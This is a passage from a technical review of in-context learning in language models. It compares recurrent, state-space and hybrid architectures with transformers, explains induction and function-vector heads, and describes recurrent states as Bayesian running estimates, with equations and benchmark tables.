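$$\delta_t = J_t\, \delta_{t-1} + r_t,$$

where $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the previous state. The correction at each position still depends on the one before it, but the dependence is now linear, as in a state-space model. A parallel algorithm can therefore find all the corrections in about $\log_2 L$ steps. For a text of 1,024 tokens this means 10 steps per round instead of 1,024 steps in sequence. In theory the method might need as many rounds as there are tokens, which would make it useless, but three rounds were enough for the networks in the experiments. The largest speedup over step-by-step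 computation was 665-fold.

Multiplying the matrices $J_t$ of an ordinary LSTM would take too much computation, since the number of operations grows with the cube of the width. Danieli and colleagues therefore altered the LSTM and GRU to give these matrices a simpler structure, much as Mamba's designers had made its state matrix diagonal. They also started from a variant of the LSTM that replaces the input gate with one minus the forget gate, so the cell cannot keep all its old content and add new content at full strength in the same step.

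Their 7-billion-parameter networks, trained on about 138 billion tokens, reached perplexities comparable to those of a transformer and a Mamba-2 model of similar size. This rules out the simplest explanation for the disappearance of LSTMs, which is that nonlinear recurrent networks cannot model language well at scale. The result is weaker evidence about in-context learning, because perplexity averages over all positions, and Lee and colleagues found that models with similar overall losses can have quite different in-context learning scores.

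Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM 7B*, instead removed the nonlinear dependence on the previous output. The original xLSTM design combined two kinds of cell, and the 7-billion-parameter model uses only the mLSTM, whose state is a matrix. Leaving out the terms that keep the numbers in a safe range, its update is

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, k_t v_t^\top,$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are a key and a value, as in attention, and the two gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are single numbers that depend only on the layer's current input. Without the gates this would be linear attention. The model has the LSTM's idea of learned gates on an additive memory, but not the feedback from $h_{t-1}$ that made LSTMs slow to train. That allowed the developers to train it on 2.3 trillion tokens, about seventeen times as many as the 7-billion-parameter networks of Danieli and colleagues.

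*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), from the group that developed xLSTM, compared it with transformers at 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. It found that xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss for the same amount of computation. The disadvantage in average loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020 therefore does not extend to the newer recurrent designs. An unmodified LSTM has not yet been trained at that scale. The network trained on trillions of tokens has linear recurrence, and the one with nonlinear recurrence was trained on comparatively little data, so it remains unknown whether the 1990s design would acquire few-shot learning from that much text.

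### Few-shot scores

Evidence on few-shot learning from text comes mostly from the newer designs, mainly xLSTM, Mamba and RWKV. Recent versions of RWKV use a matrix-valued state similar to that of linear attention. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) tested Mamba, which has no attention, on fitting simple functions and on language tasks. They reported that its in-context learning closely matched that of transformers on both.

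*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) lists four studies in which Mamba learned functions or language tasks in context, and three that found weaknesses in retrieval and in reasoning over long contexts. Two studies are on both lists, so the disagreement is largely about which tasks to test.

Beck and colleagues compared xLSTM 7B with about twenty other general-purpose models, the broadest such comparison covered here. They used the six tests of a public leaderboard maintained by the company Hugging Face. The standard prompts for three of these tests include solved examples: BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and MATH (hard mathematics problems). The table gives scores in percent for nine of the models and leaves out MATH, on which seven of the nine scored below 5 percent. The last column averages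 all six tests, including those without examples.

| Model | Type | BBH | MMLU-Pro | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Transformer | 34.9 | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| DCLM-7B | Transformer | 42.6 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 46.5 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Transformer | 54.1 | 43.5 | 37.9 |
| RWKV-6 Finch 7B | Recurrent | 34.2 | 15.4 | 23.0 |
| Codestral Mamba 7B | Recurrent | 40.5 | 19.1 | 26.1 |
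| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Recurrent | 42.9 | 22.9 | 29.0 |
| xLSTM 7B | Recurrent | 38.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 |
| Zamba2 7B | Hybrid | 48.9 | 31.9 | 33.6 |

The recurrent models are not far behind on BBH, where Falcon-Mamba equals DCLM-7B, but they clearly trail three of the four transformers on MMLU-Pro. Falcon-Mamba has a higher average than Llama 3.1, even though Llama 3.1 beats it on both of these tests, because Llama 3.1 scored only 12.5 percent on a test of following instructions, while Falcon-Mamba scored 33.5 percent.

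DCLM-7B is the most informative comparison for xLSTM 7B, since both were trained on text that the DCLM project assembled. DCLM-7B, a transformer, leads by 4.5 percentage points on BBH and 7 on MMLU-Pro. But differences in training can produce gaps of this size even when the architecture is the same. According to the table's source, Falcon-Mamba's BBH score rose from 37.3 to 42.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 17.7 to 22.9 during the last stage of its training, in which the learning rate falls. Beck and colleagues also point out that several models that outscored theirs had much larger training sets.

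Scores like these also depend heavily on in-weights learning. Isolating in-context learning would require testing models that differ only in architecture on the same questions, with and without examples, and comparing how much the examples improve each model's score.

In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues trained and compared models of about 8 billion parameters, matched for size and training data. According to Beck and colleagues, both versions of Mamba in that study lagged significantly behind the transformer. This is stronger evidence than the leaderboard that purely recurrent models are at a disadvantage at this scale, and it qualifies the near-equality that Grazzi and colleagues reported.

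### Long-context scores

Few-shot prompts in standard tests are short compared with what current models can accept. Long-context tests often require a model to retrieve one detail from many thousands of tokens. Beck and colleagues used RULER, a set of synthetic tasks in which a model must find a sentence hidden in unrelated text, answer questions about long documents, or follow a chain of variable assignments. The prompts range from about 4,000 to 131,000 tokens.

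They prepared a second version of xLSTM 7B for these tests. The ordinary version was trained on contexts of 8,192 tokens. For the second, they added long documents in the last stage of training and extended the context to 32,000 tokens. This greatly improved the RULER results, making them competitive with those of Falcon-Mamba and Codestral Mamba and better than those of two RWKV models. At 131,000 tokens, four times its longest training context, the model still averaged 20 percent.

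Llama 3.1 performed best on these tests. Its developers had trained it on contexts of up to 131,000 tokens, so its lead reflects its training as well as its architecture. Llama 2, which was trained on contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, failed completely on longer ones. An attention layer can in principle reach any token in the context, but a transformer that wasn't trained on such long texts may not be able to use them.

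The extra training on long documents left the other scores almost unchanged. The long-context version of xLSTM 7B averaged 25.7 percent on the leaderboard, compared with 26.0 percent for the ordinary version. A developer could not have told from the leaderboard alone which version handles long documents.

Average loss is just as insensitive to memory size. In a separate experiment, Beck and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter versions of xLSTM on 160 billion tokens each, varying how many heads each layer divides its memory into. Fewer heads mean larger matrices and more total state.

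| Heads per layer | Total state (megabytes) | Equivalent transformer cache (tokens) | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 268.4 | 256 | 9.58 |
| 8 | 134.2 | 128 | 9.52 |
| 16 | 67.1 | 64 | 9.52 |
| 32 | 33.6 | 32 | 9.55 |

Increasing the state size eightfold made no useful difference to perplexity. The versions with four and eight heads appeared to do better on very long contexts, but Beck and colleagues considered the experiment too small to establish the relationship. The input gate regulates how strongly the model writes each token into memory. Similarly, fixing this gate at a constant value did little harm on the standard tests but considerably worsened results on the long-context ones.

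The third column also indicates how compressed the state is. The finished xLSTM 7B has eight heads per layer, so its whole state holds as many numbers as a similar transformer's key-value cache does after 128 tokens. At 131,000 tokens, the state holds about a thousandth as many numbers as the cache. The model doesn't need to store every token in full, and most of the cache is probably irrelevant to any one question. But the model can't use the question to select what to keep unless the question comes at the start of the prompt.

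### Hybrid models

Many developers have built hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with some attention layers. Griffin was one of the first at large scale, with up to 14 billion parameters, and Google used the same design for the 9-billion-parameter RecurrentGemma. Their attention is local, covering only a window of recent tokens, so information from older tokens is available only through the recurrent state. Other hybrids from 2024 combine attention with Mamba layers, including Samba (3.8 billion parameters), the first Zamba (7 billion) and the larger Jamba.

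The main design decision is the ratio of recurrent to attention layers, because only the attention layers need a cache that grows with the text. A transformer with the dimensions of xLSTM 7B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096, would store 8,192 numbers per token in each layer if every attention head had its own keys and values. With three recurrent layers for every attention layer, only eight of the 32 layers would need this cache, so the total cache would be a quarter of the transformer's.

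Even a very small share of attention adds a lot of memory. At 131,072 tokens, a single attention layer of this kind holds about 1.07 billion numbers, 32 times as many as the complete state of xLSTM 7B. Purely recurrent models would need far larger states to store as much, and the state they need can grow steeply with what they must retain. *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal, 2026) found that, in a synthetic task, a recurrent network needed about a thousand times more state to store three linear functions as accurately as one.

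Waleffe and colleagues compared models of similar size trained on similar data, and their results support the hybrid approach. According to Beck and colleagues, the hybrid in that study outperformed the transformer, while the two Mamba models without attention did much worse than the transformer. This suggests that recurrent layers contribute something of their own, since otherwise replacing most of the attention with them should not have improved the results.

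Beck and colleagues argue that later models weaken the case for attention, citing Falcon-Mamba and Codestral Mamba as evidence that a purely recurrent model can outperform both hybrids and transformers. That holds for some pairs of models, such as Falcon-Mamba and Llama 2 in their table. But Zamba2, the only hybrid in the table, has a higher average than every purely recurrent model. It leads the best of them by 6 percentage points on BBH and by nearly 7 on MMLU-Pro, where the long-context version of xLSTM 7B has the highest purely recurrent score, 25.2 percent. Zamba2 was also trained on different data, so the comparison cannot show how much of its lead comes from its attention layers.

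## How transformers look up context with induction heads

An attention layer gives a model access to every earlier token, but the model must still find the one that helps with the next prediction. The best-understood way transformers do this is with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in small transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward networks. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues, from the same group at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. Later work has supported the mechanism but narrowed the 2022 claim.

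### Two heads in sequence

Suppose a model reads the tokens A B C A and must predict the next one. If the earlier pattern repeats, the next token is B. Finding B takes two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector already at each position, so the vector at position 2 then represents both the token B and the fact that A preceded it.

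| Position | Token | Previous token, copied in by the earlier head | Match with the current token, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 (current) | A | C | no |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 4, its query represents the current token, A, and its keys represent the previous tokens in the third column. Only the key at position 2 matches the query, so the head gives that position most of its attention weight, copies B from it and makes the model more likely to predict B.

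One layer is not enough because an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions. Before any attention layer has run, the vector at position 2 doesn't indicate that A came before it. An attention head searching for A could find the first A, at position 1, but copying from there would produce another A.

The procedure works for any two tokens, including a pair that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues used this property to identify induction heads in large models. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. During the repetition, they looked for heads that attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time and increased the predicted probability of that following token. Random sequences contain no familiar phrases, so a model can't predict the repetition from knowledge stored in its weights.

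### Matching and copying

Each attention head has one part that determines where it reads and another that determines what it writes. With $q_t = W_Q x_t$, $k_s = W_K x_s$ and $v_s = W_V x_s$, the matching score before scaling and the contribution of position $s$ to the output are

$$q_t^\top k_s = x_t^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) x_s \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_{t,s}\left(W_O W_V\right) x_s,$$

where $W_O$ is another learned matrix that converts the head's output back to the width of the layer. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the query-key or matching part, and $W_O W_V$ is the output-value or copying part. They share no weights, so researchers can study them separately.

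Let $P$ be the copying part of a previous-token head. After the earlier layer, the vector at position $s$ is roughly $x_s + P x_{s-1}$. Ignoring what that layer added to the query, the induction head's score becomes

$$x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s \;+\; x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K P\, x_{s-1}.$$

The term on the right compares the current token with the token before position $s$, as the search requires. A term of this kind drove the attention of all the induction heads in the small models that the Anthropic group analyzed. The copying part transmits the token at $s$ itself. Its matrix has mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that reading a token raises that token's score in the output. Many other heads also copy, so the matching part distinguishes an induction head.

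Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a different method in GPT-2. In this method, the earlier head at position 4 finds the first A and copies its position, 1. The induction head shifts this position forward by one and reads B from position 2. Both methods produce the same behaviour, so a behavioural test can't distinguish them.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much of the heads' effect the simple description captures, and published the results as a comment on the Anthropic paper. They used two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks, which are among the simplest that can contain an induction head, and replaced a head's attention weights with idealised ones. On their scale, 0 percent meant a loss as high as with the head removed, and 100 percent meant the loss of the intact model. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous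 token recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65 percent. Including matches on two tokens in a row, as in A B C … A B, raised this to about 75 percent, which left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers to connect induction heads with in-context learning in general. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They saved copies of each model during training and measured how much lower each copy's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, and how strongly each head behaved like an induction head.

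In ordinary models with more than one layer, both measures rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The fall in loss grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then hardly changed for the rest of training. It was about the same in small and large models. The researchers called this period a phase change, and it was visible even in the overall training loss, as a bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads, showed no bump and gained little from longer context.

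The predictions changed as they would if induction heads had formed. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, one model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Before the phase change, the transformers' loss largely stopped improving at about the 50th token in the context. The loss of Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs also levelled off, before the 100th token. The two studies used different data, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a transformer without induction heads seems to gain about as little from distant text as those LSTMs did.

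The simultaneous rise in the two measures does not prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, and other structures may have formed in the same period. Olsson and colleagues thought the most plausible alternative was that other combinations of heads formed too, since large models have room for more of them. The timing is also less certain for the large models, because the researchers had saved only 14 or 15 copies of each, compared with 200 of each small model.

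### Changing the architecture and removing heads

Olsson and colleagues also tested the connection by altering the architecture. They gave each head a "smeared key", which mixes the key at each position $j$ with the key before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is learned separately for each head. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near zero, the key at B is almost the key of the A before it, so a single layer can do what the two heads do together. If induction heads caused the phase change, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it, and deeper ones might do so earlier. Both predictions held in the one-layer and two-layer models tested. This is good evidence that matching on the previous token is what small transformers lack before the phase change. It is much weaker evidence about large models, which may have other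 mechanisms as well.

Removing heads from models gave the strongest evidence. The researchers removed one head at a time at many points in training, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations, all on small models. In models without feed-forward networks, almost all of the fall in loss depended on induction heads. Removing any other head usually appeared to increase the fall, probably because a model that predicts worse without context has more to gain from it.

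Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

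"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for large models, but it describes induction heads in them that did more than copy. While reading a sentence in German or French, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the word that came next in the English version. Another head matched patterns in made-up lines. Each line followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal, and ended with the template's number. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which had the same template, and not to "grey bird", which shared a word. On a range of similar problems, it gave about 65 percent of its attention to correct positions. The same heads also copied random sequences. This suggests that an induction head can match by meaning if earlier layers have given similar words similar vectors, but a few examples can't show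 how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

### Counting what followed

A token often has several successors in the same text, and the best prediction then depends on how often each one followed it. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) showed that transformers can learn to compute these frequencies. They generated each training sequence from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Since every sequence had its own transition probabilities, the network had to estimate them from the context.

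If the current state is $i$, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ comes next is

$$\hat{p}(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is the number of transitions out of $i$, and $k$ is the number of states. Take the sequence 0 1 2 1 0 2 2 0 0 0 1 2 1 1 2, with three states. The current state is 2, which has come up four times before. State 1 followed it twice, and states 0 and 2 once each, so the estimates are 3/7 for state 1 and 2/7 for each of the others. Overall frequencies would be useless here, because each state occurs exactly five times.

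A two-layer transformer can come close to this estimate with the circuit described above. If the induction head divides its attention equally among all the matching positions, its output gives each state's share of the successors, here one half for state 1 and a quarter for each of the others. These shares get closer to the best estimate as the sequence grows. Edelman and colleagues found this attention pattern in their trained networks, whose predictions were close to the best possible.

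At first the networks gave every state the same probability. They then learned to predict from the overall frequency of each state in the context, did so for a long time, and abruptly switched to counting how often each state had followed the current one. One-layer networks never made the switch, even with ten times as much training.

### Why induction heads form abruptly

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, traced the abruptness to how the circuit's steps depend on one another. He used a simplified version of Chan and colleagues' image-labelling task in which the class to be labelled always appeared in the context. A network with two attention layers followed by a classifier reproduced the main effects of the training data that Chan and colleagues had found in a 12-layer transformer, including the effects of burstiness and the number of classes.

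Accuracy on new classes rose slowly and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network had only learned to pick at random from the labels in the context. With 32 possible labels and eight in the context, this raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8.

Reddy explained the jump with a model of three adjustable strengths, all of which start at zero. Let $a$ be the strength of attention to the previous token, $b$ the strength of matching in the induction head, and $c$ the strength with which the classifier turns the label it receives into an answer. With $N$ labelled items, the correct label's advantage over the other labels in the context is

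$$z = c\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = b\,\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+N}.$$

Changing $b$ has no effect on $z$ while $c$ is zero, and changing $a$ has no effect while either $b$ or $c$ is zero. The attention layers therefore receive almost no training signal until the classifier has begun to work. The classifier can learn by itself to pick at random from the labels in the context. Once $c$ has grown, increases in $a$ and $b$ make each other more effective, and the loss drops steeply.

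To test this account, Reddy used only eight labels and included all of them in every context, which removed the benefit of the random strategy. Only two of six runs of a simplified network then found the in-context solution. But a partial solution does not always help. In the Markov chain experiments, transformers learned to count successors much faster when the data made overall frequencies uninformative. The difference may arise because Reddy's partial solution trained a classifier that the full solution also needed, while relying on overall frequencies mostly competed with counting successors.

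Longer contexts also delay the formation of induction heads, though by how much depends on the set-up. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analysed a simplified transformer whose weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. Only three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length. In the Markov chain models of *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), the delay grew more slowly than the context length.

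An abrupt improvement is not enough to identify an induction head, since Lee and colleagues also observed one in architectures without attention heads.

### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt made the main revision to the claim about large models, finding that few-shot accuracy depends mostly on function-vector heads. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in few-shot prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts for the same task and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. A head that raises the score considerably must carry information about which task to perform. In most of the models, adding the sum of the strongest heads' average outputs restored most of the accuracy on shuffled prompts.

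Induction heads and function-vector heads are distinct but related. In seven of the twelve models, no head ranked in the top 2 percent for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on the induction test than 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

Induction heads also form earlier than function-vector heads. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually after that. The fall in loss that Olsson and colleagues measured stayed almost constant after the phase change, so it could not have shown this later improvement.

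Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still reduced accuracy substantially, which counts against the alternative that these heads combine induction with something else. The researchers removed heads only after training, so the experiments don't show whether a model could develop function-vector heads without first forming induction heads. They propose testing this by removing induction heads during training.

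Not all later work has adopted this revision. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) supports the original claim by citing Crosbie and Shutova, who found that removing the strongest induction heads considerably reduced in-context learning on language tasks and abstract patterns. Yin and Steinhardt had already discussed that result and attributed such effects to the overlap between the two kinds of head.

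How much a model depends on induction heads also varies with the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on token sequences with an artificial structure. Removing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. This control does not rule out that some of the induction heads also carried task information, but the size of the effect suggests that predicting such sequences depends heavily on matching earlier tokens. Few-shot tasks in ordinary language often require more than this matching.

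Induction heads explain well how transformers continue sequences that repeat exactly or nearly exactly, and they contribute to the fall in loss over ordinary text. They do not explain most few-shot performance in models above a billion parameters, and it is unclear how they work in detail in such models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but still based on retrieving tokens by matching repeated sequences.

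### Recognising the task

Researchers had not identified a complete circuit behind function vectors in language models, but Gibson and colleagues found a counterpart in small transformers. They trained two-layer transformers with feed-forward networks on sequences from a fixed collection of ten-state Markov chains. Because the same chains recurred throughout training, a transformer could predict the next state either by counting how often each state followed the current one in the context, or by recognising the chain and recalling that chain's probabilities from its weights. Recognition needs less context but fails on chains outside the collection.

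With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks learned to recognise them. With more, they first formed an induction head that counts successors, then replaced this method with recognition if the collection was not too large. Beyond about 250 chains, the networks memorised a shrinking share of the collection. Gibson and colleagues estimate that the replacement stops somewhere between 5,000 and 7,000 chains, when the network can no longer reliably store any of them.

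The lower threshold depended on which method the network learned faster. Slowing only how quickly the network learned to attend to the previous token, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the chain's identity made memorising easier and raised the threshold about tenfold. So a transformer that could form an induction head may not form one if memorising is faster, much as the recurrent networks on the Omniglot task usually memorised the labels.

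To recognise a chain, the network turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, averages these vectors over the context, and combines the average with the current state:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\psi$ are functions computed mainly by the feed-forward networks, and $\hat{\pi}_n$ is the prediction for the next state. Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector. When they copied it from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network's predictions followed the first chain. The attention layer that computes the average spreads its weight over the whole context and does not search for any particular token.

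This method can also work on new chains. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that could average but could not form an induction head. When they trained it on enough chains and gave the task vector at least about 100 components, one for each pair of states, it predicted unseen chains about as well as counting successors would. Averaging requires only a running total and a count, so a network can do it without keeping the earlier tokens, and Gibson and colleagues note that a recurrent network could implement the same scheme. The scheme becomes less practical as the number of possible tokens grows. Olsson and colleagues' language models had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so covering every pair would require about 4.3 billion components, although any one text contains only a tiny fraction of those pairs.

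## Recurrent state as a running estimate

A network can learn in context by keeping a summary of the evidence so far, such as a running average, and revising it at every token. If the summary contains all the past information relevant to the next prediction, statisticians call it a sufficient statistic, and the network can discard the tokens themselves. A small sufficient statistic fits in a recurrent state however long the input is.

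### A coin with unknown bias

Suppose a network reads the results of coin flips and must give the probability that the next flip is heads. Each sequence uses a new coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the best prediction is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

The state needs to hold only the two counts. Over four flips it changes as follows.

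| Flip | State $(h, t)$ | Prediction for the next flip |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | (0, 0) | 1/2 |
| Heads | (1, 0) | 2/3 |
| Tails | (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| Heads | (2, 1) | 3/5 |
| Heads | (3, 1) | 2/3 |

The order of the flips doesn't matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same state. Twenty flips can produce more than a million sequences but only 21 pairs of heads and tails counts. An LSTM cell can keep a count by holding its forget gate near 1 and adding a fixed amount whenever the coin lands heads.

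The network can learn the formula from training, without anyone programming it in. Among all training sequences that begin with three heads and a tail, the fifth flip is heads two-thirds of the time, because coins biased towards heads produce more of these sequences, so predicting two-thirds gives the lowest average loss. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) made this argument for meta-training in general in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. The loss is lowest when the network predicts like a Bayesian reasoner who knows the distribution of tasks. To reach that minimum, the network must be able to represent the solution and training must find it.

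They also trained an LSTM with 20 cells on sequences of ten flips. When they plotted its states along the two main directions of variation, the points formed a lattice much like a diagram of the possible pairs $(h, t)$.

### A rule shared by all examples

In a few-shot prompt, the unknown is usually the rule that connects questions to answers. Let $p_n(\theta)$ be the probability of rule $\theta$ after $n$ examples, each with a question $x$ and an answer $y$. Bayes' rule gives

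$$p_n(\theta) = \frac{p_{n-1}(\theta)\; p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p_{n-1}(\theta')\; p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta')}.$$

The new probabilities depend only on the old ones and the latest example, so the network can update them without returning to earlier examples.

For example, one rule picks the larger of two numbers and another picks the first. The two rules are equally likely at the start, and 10 percent of answers are errors that give the other number.

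| Example | Chance of this answer under "larger" | Chance under "first" | Probability of "larger" afterwards | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 → 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 2.20 |
| 7, 2 → 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 2.20 |
| 5, 9 → 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.988 | 4.39 |

The second example changes nothing because both rules predict the same answer. If the next question is "1, 6", the network should give the answer 6 a probability of $0.988 \times 0.9 + 0.012 \times 0.1$, or about 0.89.

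The last column shows how closely this resembles a recurrent step. The log odds $\ell_n$ are the logarithm of the first rule's probability divided by the second's, and they change by addition:

$$\ell_n = \ell_{n-1} + \log \frac{p(y_n \mid x_n, \text{larger})}{p(y_n \mid x_n, \text{first})}.$$

An LSTM's cell state changes in the same way when its forget gate is at 1. The sigmoid function, which the LSTM already uses in its gates, turns the log odds back into a probability. With more candidate rules, the state needs about one number for each. The network must also store each question until its answer arrives, and can then discard both the question and the answer.

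In this scheme, the weights store the rules and the state records only how plausible each one is. The network can therefore select among rules it learned in training, but its state has no entry for any other rule. The coin example is less restrictive because two counts are enough to estimate any bias.

### Hidden Markov models

The coin's bias and the rule stay the same throughout a sequence. In a hidden Markov model, the hidden state changes between tokens, so the estimate must change with it. Let $p_t(j)$ be the probability that the hidden state is $j$ after the tokens $o_1, \dots, o_t$. The standard method for updating it, the forward algorithm, has two steps:

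$$m_t(j) = \sum_i T_{ij}\, p_{t-1}(i), \qquad p_t(j) = \frac{E_j(o_t)\, m_t(j)}{\sum_i E_i(o_t)\, m_t(i)}.$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from hidden state $i$ to hidden state $j$, and $E_j(o)$ is the probability that state $j$ emits token $o$. The first step predicts the new hidden state, and the second corrects this prediction using the new token.

For example, suppose there are two hidden states. The first has probability 0.8, and each state persists with probability 0.9. After one transition, the first state's probability is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. If the next token is three times as likely in the first state as in the second, observing it raises that probability to about 0.90.

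An LSTM also combines its previous output with the current token at every step. If $T$ and $E$ are the same throughout training, its weights can store them and its state can hold the changing probabilities. This probably helps explain why LSTMs did so well on the text that Xie and colleagues generated from five fixed hidden Markov models. A transformer layer has no state of its own to pass from one token to the next, so it must work out the estimate from the whole context at each position.

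The advantage does not extend to every hidden Markov problem. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) generated each sequence from a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five tokens, and described the model in a header. They measured how far the entropy (the uncertainty, in bits) of a network's predictions was from the exact value. The average error was 0.411 bits for the LSTM, 0.049 for a transformer and 0.024 for Mamba. A feed-forward network did about as well as the LSTM, with an error of 0.40 bits.

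The LSTM came within 0.009 bits on another task, in which each sequence used a new one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. Each input appeared only once, so the network could not look up its answer and only had to rule out outputs that had already appeared. A list of 20 yes-or-no entries is enough to record which outputs those are. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but cannot update an estimate of something that changes.

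That conclusion is too broad, since the hidden state also changed in Xie and colleagues' text. In the newer experiment, the LSTM also had to read $T$ and $E$ from the header, keep them in its state and apply them at every step. Training settings may matter too. Agarwal and colleagues tuned another transformer of almost the same size for this task and report an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the error in the comparison. They repeated the LSTM's training five times with similar results, which rules out an unlucky starting point but not a poor choice of settings.

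### Comparing an LSTM's state with a Bayesian one

A network can make the right predictions without keeping the same summary of past observations as a Bayesian predictor. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both behaviour and internal state. They trained ten LSTMs on each of 14 tasks whose best solution they could calculate, using sequences of 20 steps. In ten of the tasks, the network predicted random draws, such as coin flips or numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean. In the other four, it repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payoffs.

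The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the best possible predictors and players. To compare the internal states, Mikulik and colleagues gave the LSTM and the Bayesian program the same inputs. They then trained a small feed-forward network to convert the LSTM's state into the program's, which for coin flips is the pair of counts. They ran the program from the converted state and checked whether its output matched the LSTM's. They also converted the program's state into an LSTM state, ran the LSTM from it and compared the outputs.

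The conversion from LSTM to program worked well on both types of task, but the reverse conversion did not always reproduce the right output. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM keeping more information than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the LSTM in two different states, in which case no function can convert one pair of counts into both. Training rewards good predictions and does not penalise unnecessary detail. The method may also have contributed, since it reconstructed only the two to four main components of the LSTM's state from the counts and set the rest to their averages.

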